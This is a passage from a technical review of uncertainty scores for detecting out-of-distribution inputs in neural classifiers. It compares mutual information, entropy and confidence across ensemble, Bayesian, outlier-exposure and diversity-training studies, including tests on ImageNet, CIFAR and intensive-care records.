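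Their own experiments suggest that diversity matters a lot. On artificial data shaped like two interleaved crescents, MI from dropout was low near the training data, but also in a band extending well beyond them. An ordinary ensemble reduced this effect, and an anchored ensemble almost removed it. In an anchored ensemble, a penalty keeps each network's weights near its own randomly drawn values, which helps keep the networks different.

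The theorem also describes a special kind of unfamiliar input, one that moves infinitely far from the training data. A blood-test result recorded in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large, but pixels in an ordinary image file have a fixed range, so a photograph of a new class cannot move infinitely far away. Ulmer and Cinà restrict their argument to real-valued features and leave networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, as an open question.

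Proposed remedies include Bayesian additions to the network and distance-aware models. A model with one feature shows what Bayesian additions could achieve. Let the difference between the logits be $\theta x$, with a Gaussian posterior for $\theta$ whose mean lies $r$ standard deviations from zero. For very large $x$, each draw of $\theta$ predicts one class with near certainty, and the sign of $\theta$ decides which. The posterior standard deviation usually shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of training examples, so four times as much data doubles $r$.

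| Amount of training data | $r$ | Confidence in the limit | MI in the limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial amount | 1 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 4 times as much | 2 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 9 times as much | 3 | 0.999 | 0.010 |

The Bayesian layer prevents complete certainty far from the data, but this effect soon weakens as the amount of data grows. When the amount of data increases ninefold, MI on these distant inputs falls by a factor of more than 40. The $1/n$ approximation applies to a fixed input once $n$ is large enough, and these inputs are too far from the data for it to apply here. If MI on ID inputs falls only ninefold, the MI of a distant input can drop below theirs. The concern of Li and colleagues then applies to MI too.

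Distance-aware models make uncertainty depend explicitly on the distance between an input and the training data. This can keep MI high for distant inputs even if several ordinary networks would all extrapolate in the same direction. Such models often measure distance between internal features, so they can't help when the features of a new class overlap with those of a known one, as happened with dogs in Li and colleagues' network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks.

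### A test on hospital patients

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, used intensive-care records to test whether uncertainty scores could detect corrupted measurements and changes of hospital, both realistic problems for medical classifiers. Their classifiers used data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The MIMIC-III data set contributed 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU contributed 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Each stay had 588 features summarising 14 measurements, such as heart rate and temperature.

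The researchers computed confidence and entropy for single networks. They used entropy, MI and the standard deviation of the predictions for dropout, several types of ensemble and a Bayesian network. They also tested two baselines that model the patient data without predicting death. These were a probabilistic form of principal component analysis and an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it.

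The first test multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and was repeated with 100 features. For most models, AUROC fell as the factor increased, even though larger errors should be easier to detect, and it ended up far below 50% with every score. This is what the theorem would suggest if the networks extrapolate in the same way. For example, if they have all learned that a high heart rate increases the risk of death, they will all predict death with very high confidence when the value is absurdly high, but their predictions for an ordinary patient may be less confident.

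The two baselines, the anchored ensemble and the Bayesian network avoided this failure. But the Bayesian network was poor at its main task, predicting death in MIMIC-III, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it had not fitted the data well. The anchored ensemble is a more encouraging exception because its AUROC was 0.84.

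In the second test, the researchers removed a group of patients from the training data, such as women, patients with epilepsy or emergency admissions, and then tried to detect that group as OOD. All the methods failed, including the baselines, except on newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed significantly from the other patients in 70% of the features. Some of these failures are weak evidence against MI. Women in MIMIC-III differed from the other patients in only 31% of the features, so a model trained on men may have had good reason to be confident about them.

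The emergency admissions in MIMIC-III are a more worrying case. Most models trained without them predicted death among these patients with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.75. For models trained without planned admissions, the range on those patients was 0.86 to 0.88. The models were clearly worse on emergency patients, but their uncertainty scores detected these patients hardly better than chance.

The last test used each data set as OOD data for models trained on the other. The two baselines again did best. The anchored ensemble and the Bayesian network had some success detecting eICU patients after training on MIMIC-III, but not the reverse. The two data sets were clearly different, with almost no overlap in a two-dimensional projection. Yet an ordinary network predicted deaths in the unfamiliar data set with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than in its own. Low epistemic uncertainty about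 the outcome may therefore have been justified for these patients, even though it made them impossible to recognise as OOD.

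## Which score detects unfamiliar inputs best when the model is fixed

Theory does not settle whether MI or entropy is the better detector, so experiments are needed. The most informative ones compute every score from the same trained networks on the same images, so that any difference in AUROC comes from the score, not the training. These studies still disagree. MI is clearly worse than entropy in one, about equal to it in others, and clearly better than confidence in another.

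### An ensemble on 200 ImageNet classes

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tests the idea that networks in an ensemble disagree more on inputs far from the training data. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used low-dimensional artificial data. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species. The rest include textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

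| Score | Nine collections: AUROC | Nine collections: FPR@95 | Near-ImageNet-200: AUROC | Near-ImageNet-200: FPR@95 | iNaturalist: AUROC | iNaturalist: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, one network | 84.47 | 66.55 | 77.56 | 82.21 | 88.40 | 60.83 |
| Entropy, one network | 85.98 | 62.12 | 78.18 | 82.33 | 89.64 | 59.22 |
| Confidence, ensemble | 86.67 | 63.53 | 79.28 | 81.27 | 89.95 | 59.15 |
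| Predictive entropy, ensemble | 88.21 | 57.97 | 79.70 | 80.85 | 91.05 | 57.19 |
| Average entropy, ensemble | 88.07 | 57.48 | 79.75 | 80.40 | 91.67 | 52.31 |
| MI, ensemble | 83.46 | 78.84 | 77.94 | 84.18 | 81.97 | 90.05 |

Mutual information (MI) had the lowest mean AUROC, even below the confidence of a single network, which takes a fifth of the computation. The gap was small on Near-ImageNet-200 and large on iNaturalist, where MI accepted 90% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The entropy of one network accepted 59% at its own 95% threshold.

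Going from one network's confidence to an ensemble's MI involves three changes, and these results also show the effect of each. Averaging the five predictions raised the mean AUROC of confidence by 2.2 points. Replacing confidence with entropy added another 1.5 points. Subtracting the networks' average entropy to get MI then lowered the mean AUROC by almost 5 points.

### Unsure networks and confident networks

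Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor result to high average entropy. On most OOD images, each network already spreads its probability over several classes. MI is high only when networks confidently predict different classes, so it stays low on these images. The paper's description of average entropy as "much lower" on OOD data must be a slip. Their tests treated high average entropy as a sign of OOD and achieved an AUROC of 88%, which would have been below 50% if OOD images had lower values. The caption of the accompanying plot also describes OOD images with high average entropy and low MI.

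An invented example with two networks and four classes shows the effect:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult | (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) | 0.78 | 0.533 | 0.436 | 0.097 |
| Unfamiliar, both networks unsure | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.30 | 1.366 | 1.332 | 0.034 |
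| Unfamiliar, both networks confident | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Confidence and predictive entropy rank both unfamiliar images as more OOD-like than the familiar one. MI misranks the unsure case because it is lower there than on the familiar image, even though the two networks favour different classes in the unsure case and the same class on the familiar image.

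This is a tendency, not a mathematical necessity. Predictive entropy can't exceed $\ln K$, so MI can't exceed $\ln K$ minus the average entropy. With 200 classes, $\ln K$ is 5.30 nats, but using five networks already limits MI to $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. The average entropy lowers that limit only when it exceeds 3.69 nats. Below that, networks with uncertain predictions can still disagree as strongly as networks with confident ones. For example, two networks that each spread their probability evenly over ten classes, with no class in common, have an average entropy of 2.30 nats and an MI of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two networks. Presumably this rarely happens because networks trained on the same images tend to spread their probability over the same classes.

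Xia and Bouganis also compared ID and OOD images with the same average entropy. If disagreement added information, the OOD images should have had higher MI. Their MI was slightly higher for the texture images, where predictive entropy also detected OOD inputs better than average entropy did. In the other two collections compared, MI was distributed very similarly for ID and OOD images. MI also varied much less than average entropy. Predictive entropy is the sum of MI and average entropy, so it mostly followed average entropy, which explains why the mean AUROCs of predictive entropy and average entropy are only 0.14 points apart.

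MI performed best on one of the nine collections, ImageNet-O, which contains only images that a ResNet had confidently mislabelled. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble's networks were also more confident on these images, so they could disagree more strongly. The selection process may also have helped MI because it guaranteed that one network was confidently wrong, while others might not make the same mistake. If all the networks had confidently given an image the same label, as could happen with the viceroy butterfly, MI would have been low too. Xia and Bouganis mention a similar effect in machine translation, where measures of disagreement can detect inputs that models confidently copy instead of translating.

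Although the ensemble's disagreement was a poor score, averaging its networks' scores improved detection. Xia and Bouganis treat each network as a separate OOD detector that makes its own errors. Suppose one network has an entropy of 0.5 on an ID image and 0.4 on an OOD image, which is the wrong order. If a second network has 0.3 and 0.9, the averages are 0.4 and 0.65, and the order is correct. To support averaging, they use Jensen's inequality, which ensures that the log loss of the averaged detector is no higher than the mean log loss of the separate ones. The inequality does not guarantee a higher AUROC, but average entropy beat the entropy of one network by 2.1 points. Averaging the energy score over the five networks gave the highest AUROC, 90.2%.

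### Smaller gaps on CIFAR

On CIFAR images, entropy and MI are much closer. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on ensembles of five large convolutional networks and averaged the results over 25 runs.

Training several copies of a large pretrained model takes a lot of computation, so Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, let the copies share most of their weights. They split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a list of numbers, the singular values, that set how strongly each direction contributes. All members of the ensemble keep the pretrained directions, but each learns its own singular values, biases and final classification layer. This typically adds around 1% or less to the number of parameters. The members start about 1% or less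 apart and drift further apart during training. Using pretrained image transformers, the team compared an ensemble of four such members with four separately trained models.

| Training images | OOD images | Ensemble | AUROC: predictive entropy | AUROC: MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5 convolutional networks | 97.73 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 5 convolutional networks | 92.13 | 91.33 |
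| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 5 convolutional networks | 90.06 | 90.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 5 convolutional networks | 82.95 | 82.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 4 separate transformers | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 4 transformers with shared directions | 83.9 | 82.7 |

Entropy did better than MI in four of these six comparisons and worse in two, and the largest gap was 1.2 points. The convolutional results are more reliable because the transformer results come from a single run.

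Turkoglu and colleagues conclude that MI is the more informative score for OOD detection. Their results support this only for the separately trained transformers, and even there MI had a slightly worse FPR@95 (57.0% against 56.7%). For their own method, entropy was better on both AUROC and FPR@95. They also point out that, with shared directions, mean MI was 3.4 times as high on OOD images as on ID images, compared with 3.2 times with separate networks. Such ratios are a poor guide to detection, because AUROC depends on how much the two distributions overlap. With shared directions, entropy's ratio was only 3.0, yet its AUROC was higher than MI's.

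For the ensemble with shared directions, mean predictive entropy on the OOD images was 1.728 nats and mean MI was only 0.026 nats. MI therefore made up 1.5% of the entropy, compared with 28% for separate networks. Although the members barely disagreed, MI still had an AUROC of 82.7%, because small disagreements can rank inputs as well as large ones. Disagreement contributed almost nothing to predictive entropy's good result on this ensemble, since that score is nearly the same as the members' average entropy.

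### Ambiguous digits

Entropy has the weakness of being high on ambiguous ID inputs. Such tests mostly miss this because standard image collections contain few ambiguous inputs, as their creators chose clear examples. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to expose the problem by adding digits with several plausible labels to MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained single networks on it and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, as OOD data.

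Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, as it should. Its values for the clothing images ranged from low to high, so it could not separate these OOD images from the digits as a whole. The values also varied between networks trained on the same digits, so the same picture of a shoe could have low entropy under one network and high entropy under another.

MI measures that inconsistency. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated this with five networks on an artificial task with a single input feature. The training data had conflicting labels in two regions and no points in the gap between them. Every network had high entropy in the ambiguous regions, while in the gap some were confident and others were not. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high in both the ambiguous regions and the gap, but MI was high only in the gap.

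A small share of ambiguous ID inputs can worsen entropy's FPR@95 much more than its AUROC. Suppose entropy is lowest on clear digits, higher on OOD images and highest on ambiguous digits. If 4% of the ID digits are ambiguous, the AUROC is 96%, and FPR@95 is zero because a threshold below all the OOD images still accepts 96% of the ID digits. If 6% are ambiguous, the AUROC only falls to 94%, but FPR@95 rises to 100%, because accepting 95% of the ID digits now requires a threshold above all the OOD images. Real distributions overlap, so the jump is less abrupt, but the effect on FPR@95 can still be much larger.

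For OOD detection, Mukhoti and colleagues replace both scores with the density of a network's internal features. They model each class's features with a Gaussian and flag inputs whose features have a low density. With one network trained on CIFAR-10, this detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 91.3%, the same as the MI of five networks. The method works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. On Dirty-MNIST, it separated clothing from digits with a ResNet-18 whose layers had a limit on how much they could stretch distances. It failed with two older architectures that had neither this limit nor the ResNet's shortcut connections.

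### Comparisons that favour MI

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a clear advantage for MI. They trained Bayesian networks on two tasks and computed all scores from the same posterior samples, averaging over five seeds. In one task, the networks classified clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and the OOD images were handwritten Japanese characters. In the other, they predicted death among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, and the OOD patients were newborns, the one group that Ulmer and colleagues had managed to detect in these records.

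| Score | Clothing: AUROC | Intensive care: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Variance, summed over classes | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| MI | 72.4 | 80.2 |
| Per-class MI, summed over classes | 73.5 | 81.5 |

The comparison does not include predictive entropy, but the hospital task has only two classes, so entropy and confidence rank its inputs identically. Entropy would therefore also score 68.8% if the confidence is that of the averaged prediction. MI's 11-point lead would then come entirely from subtracting the average entropy. Ambiguous ID cases are a plausible reason the subtraction helps, since the outcome for many intensive-care patients is uncertain however much data a model has.

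Per-class MI is a single class's term in the sum that approximates MI from class variances. Toure and Stephens designed it to show which classes a model is unsure about. On the Japanese characters, the term for "bag" was 19 times as high as on clothing, and the term for "trouser" was 16 times as high. For pullovers, coats, sneakers and ankle boots, the factor was below four, perhaps because predictions already differ between samples on familiar images of these similar items. The sum detected the characters better than any single class's term, the best of which was "bag", with an AUROC of 68.3%.

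The sum's lead over exact MI is small, at 1.1 and 1.3 points, with standard deviations across seeds of up to 1.7. For an ordinary ensemble on the hospital data, the lead was only 0.1 points, with 75.3% for the sum, 75.2% for MI and 75.0% for variance. Switching from Bayesian networks to an ensemble on these data lowered MI's result by 5 points, more than the gap between MI and either of the other disagreement scores. Toure and Stephens conclude that the posterior approximation matters at least as much as the choice of measure, and they warn against treating any of these scores as universally reliable.

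Another of their experiments shows that MI does not always exclude ambiguity. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, which makes the data noisier without making any input less familiar. MI changed little in networks whose layers were all Bayesian. For each 1% change in average entropy, it changed by at most 0.04% with a simplified, low-rank posterior over the weights, and by 0.11% on average with a full-rank posterior on Fashion-MNIST. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian output part on CIFAR-10, MI changed by 0.7% to 1.8% for the same change in entropy. MI may therefore lose its advantage on ambiguous data when the posterior covers only the last part of a network, which is how most users apply the Laplace approximation.

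Hofman and colleagues, whose scoring-rule framework includes all three scores, also recommend MI for OOD detection. They compared it with the epistemic parts of the uncertainty under Brier loss and zero-one loss:

| Training images | OOD images | Posterior samples | MI | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 82.9 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
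| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 84.5 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Dropout | 71.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Laplace | 78.9 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Dropout | 96.9 | 58.0 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Laplace | 99.4 | 95.6 | 98.3 |

MI had the highest AUROC in these seven comparisons and in the other sixteen they report, which include a transformer trained on photographs of food. All 23 comparisons are between measures of disagreement, and none includes predictive entropy or confidence. The results are therefore compatible with those of Xia and Bouganis, because MI can be the best measure of disagreement even on an ensemble where entropy or confidence detects unfamiliar inputs better.

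Hofman and colleagues attribute the weak results under zero-one loss to the score ignoring how confident the predictions are. Many ID and OOD inputs probably tie at zero. The Brier version was almost as good as MI on CIFAR-10 but sometimes far worse on ImageNet, possibly because ImageNet has more classes. Suppose two networks each spread their probability evenly over a hundred classes, with no class in common. MI is 0.69 nats, but the Brier score is only 0.005 because every squared difference is tiny. If the networks instead predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for a familiar image, both measures give 0.02. The Brier version, unlike MI, therefore ranks the familiar image as more suspicious.

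A larger benchmark does not resolve the disagreement, because it varies the model as well as the score. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, with a ResNet-50 as the base network. An ordinary ensemble clearly outperformed a single network on two far-OOD collections, iNaturalist and textures. However, the benchmark scores each method by its own measure of epistemic uncertainty, and a single network has no MI, so its baseline must use a different score. The ensemble's lead therefore combines the effects of averaging and of the score, and does not necessarily contradict the finding that MI did worse than a single network's entropy on iNaturalist. Evidential networks were again among the worst methods.

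### What decides between the scores

Predictive entropy is average entropy plus MI, so the choice between predictive entropy and MI depends on whether average entropy helps detect OOD inputs. Using average entropy alone as a score tests this. If its AUROC is well above 50%, as it was for most of Xia and Bouganis's collections, the networks are usually less sure on OOD inputs than on ID ones, and subtracting average entropy to get MI discards useful evidence. Subtracting it should help if its AUROC is near or below 50%.

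Ambiguous in-distribution (ID) data lower the AUROC of entropy by raising the average entropy of familiar inputs. A developer can check for ambiguity before deployment by asking several people to label a sample of ID inputs and counting how often they disagree. If they disagree about many inputs, mutual information (MI) is the natural choice, provided that the posterior samples agree about those inputs.

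Confident predictions on OOD inputs also lower it, but a developer can't measure them without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. MI has an advantage only if the confident networks predict different classes, as they apparently did on ImageNet-O. If they all make the same confident prediction, confidence, entropy and MI all fail.

The type of shift affects the result through the same two quantities. The labels near-OOD and far-OOD do not predict the result well. MI trailed predictive entropy by 1.8 points on Near-ImageNet-200 and by 9.1 on iNaturalist. With Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensembles, it trailed by only 0.6 on SVHN, even though SVHN's digits look very different from the training images. A far-OOD image can make every network's prediction uncertain, which favours entropy, or produce confident but conflicting predictions across networks, which favours MI.

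Confidence was never the best score for OOD detection in these comparisons, but it needs only one network and also detects misclassified ID inputs. When Turkoglu and colleagues rejected the most uncertain CIFAR-100 test images, the remaining images had fewer errors with confidence as the score than with MI. With separately trained transformers and 20% of the images rejected, accuracy on the rest was 94.2% with confidence and 92.4% with MI.

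## How training objectives move each score

A training objective can raise predictive entropy on unfamiliar inputs by making each network less certain or by making the networks disagree more. Either change usually makes confidence and predictive entropy better detection scores. MI improves as a score only if disagreement grows, and making each network less certain can reduce MI.

### Uniform predictions on outliers

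Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term to cross-entropy for a set of OOD examples shown to the classifier during training. Their confidence loss has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\bigl[\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\bigr]$$

where $U$ gives every class the same probability and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. With two classes, the KL divergence is 0.02 for the prediction (0.60, 0.40) and 0.83 for (0.95, 0.05), so the penalty falls mainly on confident predictions.

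Lee and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on SVHN digits, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD examples. Confidence then better separated the digits from OOD images, including scenes, Tiny ImageNet pictures and random noise that were not used in training.

The choice of OOD examples matters, however. In a two-dimensional test with two classes, when they drew 100 OOD training points from a large square, the network remained overconfident near the training data. With 100 points from a smaller square around the data, it was confident only close to the labelled examples. They concluded that outliers near the training data are the most useful, and trained a generative network to produce such images.

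Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real images instead. Outlier exposure takes a trained classifier and fine-tunes it briefly with essentially the same loss. (Their second term is the cross-entropy between $U$ and the prediction, which differs from the KL divergence only by the constant $\ln K$.) The SVHN and CIFAR classifiers saw outliers from a huge set of small web images, and the other two saw ImageNet classes outside the usual thousand. The tests used other OOD collections, with confidence as the score:

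| Training images | AUROC before | AUROC after | ID inputs rejected before | ID inputs rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

The last two columns give the percentage of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. This is the reverse of FPR@95 as defined here.

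Real, varied outliers worked much better than artificial ones. With the generative method of Lee and colleagues, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and outlier exposure then raised it to 97.2%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the generative method, because Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned it for each OOD dataset. Using noisy copies of training images as outliers did not help, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. Using CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, probably because ten classes offer too little variety.

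These gains are all in confidence, but entropy should improve as well.

### Two networks and one unfamiliar input

MI can move in the opposite direction. Suppose two networks in an ensemble make the predictions in the first row for an OOD input, and outlier exposure changes them to those in the second row.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
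| Before | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.775 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.097 |
| After | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.525 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

Confidence falls and predictive entropy rises, so both scores give stronger evidence that the input is OOD. MI falls by a factor of nearly 80, which makes the input look more familiar. The loss applies to each network separately and has no term for their disagreement, but two predictions close to uniform are also close to each other. If training succeeds completely, MI on the outliers is zero.

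Outlier exposure that works only partly can instead raise MI on inputs that all the networks had confidently given the same label. If both networks start at (0.95, 0.05), MI is zero. If training then moves one to (0.90, 0.10) and the other to (0.50, 0.50), MI rises to 0.10. Prior Networks avoid the conflict because their target for OOD inputs is a flat distribution over predictions.

AUROC also depends on the scores of ID inputs, so the change on an OOD input does not determine it by itself. Suppose the same two networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03) for an ID image, which gives an MI of 0.0027. Fine-tuning lowers the OOD input's MI from 0.097 to 0.0013, so MI ranks the pair correctly before fine-tuning but wrongly afterwards. The predictions for the ID image are closer together, but its MI is higher because a given difference in probability adds more to MI when the class is unlikely.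 If fine-tuning also moves the second network's prediction for the ID image to (0.985, 0.015), the image's MI drops to 0.0003 and MI ranks the pair correctly again. Confidence ranks the pair correctly throughout.

### The score that outlier exposure learns

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the prediction that minimises the expected confidence loss. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ is an ID example and not a training outlier, and let $\pi_k(x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ if it is ID. For an ID example, the target is the label, which is $k$ with probability $\pi_k(x)$. For an outlier, the target is uniform. The best single prediction is the weighted average of the two targets:

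$$p_k(x) = r(x)\,\pi_k(x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

The confidence of this prediction is

$$r(x)\left(\max_k \pi_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{1}{K}$$

Confidence therefore mixes the probability that the input is ID with how clear its class would be. If the OOD inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training outliers, the best score is $r(x)$ alone, which a network could learn by simply separating ID images from outliers. An example with ten classes shows the difference:

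| Image | $r$ | Class probabilities if ID | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 1 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Possibly an outlier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.68 |

Confidence ranks the ambiguous image as more OOD-like than the possible outlier, while entropy and $r$ do the reverse. Entropy does better here because outlier exposure spreads probability over all ten classes, whereas the ambiguous image has only two plausible labels. Outlier exposure may therefore help entropy more than confidence when ambiguous ID inputs are common. This follows from the formula, but Bitterwolf and colleagues do not derive it for entropy.

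The same analysis covers two related objectives. One adds a background class for outliers, and the probability of this class is $1 - r(x)$. The other trains the energy score to be low on ID inputs and high on outliers. With the optimal logits, energy ranks inputs as $r$ does, but the softmax probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier. Energy training can succeed completely without changing confidence, entropy or the MI of an ensemble, because it can shift all of an input's logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

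These methods performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way. The theory describes the optimal solution, but a real network may be far from it. This gap is especially important for MI, because if every network in an ensemble reached the optimum, all would make the same prediction and MI would be zero on every input, familiar or not. After outlier exposure, MI's ranking of inputs therefore depends entirely on how the networks deviate from the optimum.

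### Rewarding disagreement

Other objectives directly reward disagreement between networks. In the two-network example, such a loss might leave the first network's prediction at (0.95, 0.05) and move the second's to (0.05, 0.95). MI rises from 0.097 to 0.495. The two predictions average to (0.5, 0.5), so confidence and predictive entropy also become better scores. Only average entropy becomes a worse score, because it falls from 0.44 to 0.20.

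A loss can't reward disagreement on every input without conflicting with the labels. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, concentrate it on difficult training images. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that two networks give to the class favoured by the first, their diversity term is

$$-\ln\bigl(p(1-q) + q(1-p)\bigr)$$

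This is lowest when one probability is near 1 and the other near 0. The term's weight is proportional to the ensemble's loss on the image, so it acts mostly on images the ensemble gets wrong. Each training step applies the term to one random pair of networks to save computation.

They also propose a matching score, the predictive diversity score, which takes the highest probability that any network gives to each class and adds these up. The published formula also divides by the number of classes, which does not affect the ranking. The sum is 1 if all the networks agree and 5 if five networks are each certain of a different class. The score is closely related to MI. Dividing the sum by the number of networks gives the probability of correctly guessing which network a label came from, while MI measures how much information the label gives about which network it came from.

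The experiments used five ImageNet classifiers that shared a pretrained transformer and differed only in the last two layers. The two OOD collections below contain classes outside ImageNet, and the numbers are AUROC percentages.

| Score | Ensemble | iNaturalist | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Ordinary | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| Confidence | Diversified | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| Diversity score | Ordinary | 59.2 | 58.9 |
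| Diversity score | Diversified | 97.7 | 94.1 |

Diversity training improved detection by less than half a point when confidence was the score and by more than 35 points when the diversity score was used. Most of the larger gain came from the diversity score's poor performance on the ordinary ensemble. Its networks predicted only 1.2 different classes per OpenImages-O image on average, so there was little disagreement to measure. Comparing each ensemble's best score gives a more useful estimate of the benefit, which is 1.9 points on iNaturalist and 3.0 on OpenImages-O.

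Even these gains are probably overstated, because Rubinstein and colleagues report the ensembles that did best on the OOD test collections. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 85.5% to 82.9%. An appendix lists the same AUROCs with an accuracy of 85.3% and does not explain the difference.

The appendix also gives the diversified ensemble's AUROCs with other scores. Predictive entropy reached 96.0% on iNaturalist and 91.6% on OpenImages-O, but MI reached only 58.6% and 57.6%. There are no corresponding values for an ordinary ensemble, so the gain from diversification under these scores is unknown.

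The MI result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The mean diversity score was 4.06 on iNaturalist and 1.54 on ordinary ImageNet images. By Fano's inequality and a related bound, mean MI must then have been at least 0.86 nats on iNaturalist and at most 0.43 on ImageNet, so MI should have been a useful detector. But predictive entropy and average entropy had almost identical AUROCs, which suggests that the networks used to compute them barely disagreed. The appendix may have used a different ensemble for some scores.

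### One objective under all three scores

In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) report results for confidence, entropy and MI in spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses over several time steps. To avoid running several full networks, they freeze one trained network and attach five small classification heads. When trained with cross-entropy alone, the heads tend to make similar predictions because they receive the same features and labels.

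Their loss blurs about 30% of the training images and treats them differently from the rest:

$$\text{cross-entropy on clean images} - 0.3 \times \text{MI on blurred images}$$

The blurred images have no label in this loss, so the heads can make different predictions for them. The team chose blur after testing several kinds of corruption on five separately trained networks. Mean MI was 0.02 nats on clean images and 0.29 on heavily blurred ones, the highest value for any corruption.

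The networks learned to classify EuroSAT satellite images into ten types of land use. Two other remote-sensing collections, UCM and AID, served as OOD data. Each entry shows the AUROC with cross-entropy heads, then the AUROC with the new loss, for three frozen networks with five heads each.

| Network | OOD images | Confidence | Predictive entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | UCM | 95.10 → 97.12 | 95.60 → 97.51 | 93.25 → 95.97 |
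| Transformer | AID | 95.97 → 97.29 | 96.55 → 97.68 | 94.40 → 96.45 |
| Convolutional | UCM | 91.30 → 92.10 | 91.69 → 92.48 | 91.34 → 92.68 |
| Convolutional | AID | 92.59 → 93.12 | 93.00 → 93.51 | 92.55 → 92.92 |

MI gained the most in three of the four comparisons, as expected from a loss that rewards MI. Confidence and entropy also gained in all four, and entropy was still the best score in three. Training to increase one score can therefore leave another as the better detector.

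The ranking of the gains also depends on the baseline. The new heads outperformed five separately trained transformers on UCM by 2.3 points under confidence, 2.0 under entropy and only 0.8 under MI. The predictions of separate networks already differ in useful ways, so these networks are a stronger baseline for MI than heads whose predictions have become similar.

AUROC and FPR@95 did not always improve together. On another dataset whose classes overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's, the convolutional version's AUROC with MI as the score rose from 89.7% to 90.6%, but its FPR@95 worsened from 36.0% to 39.5%.

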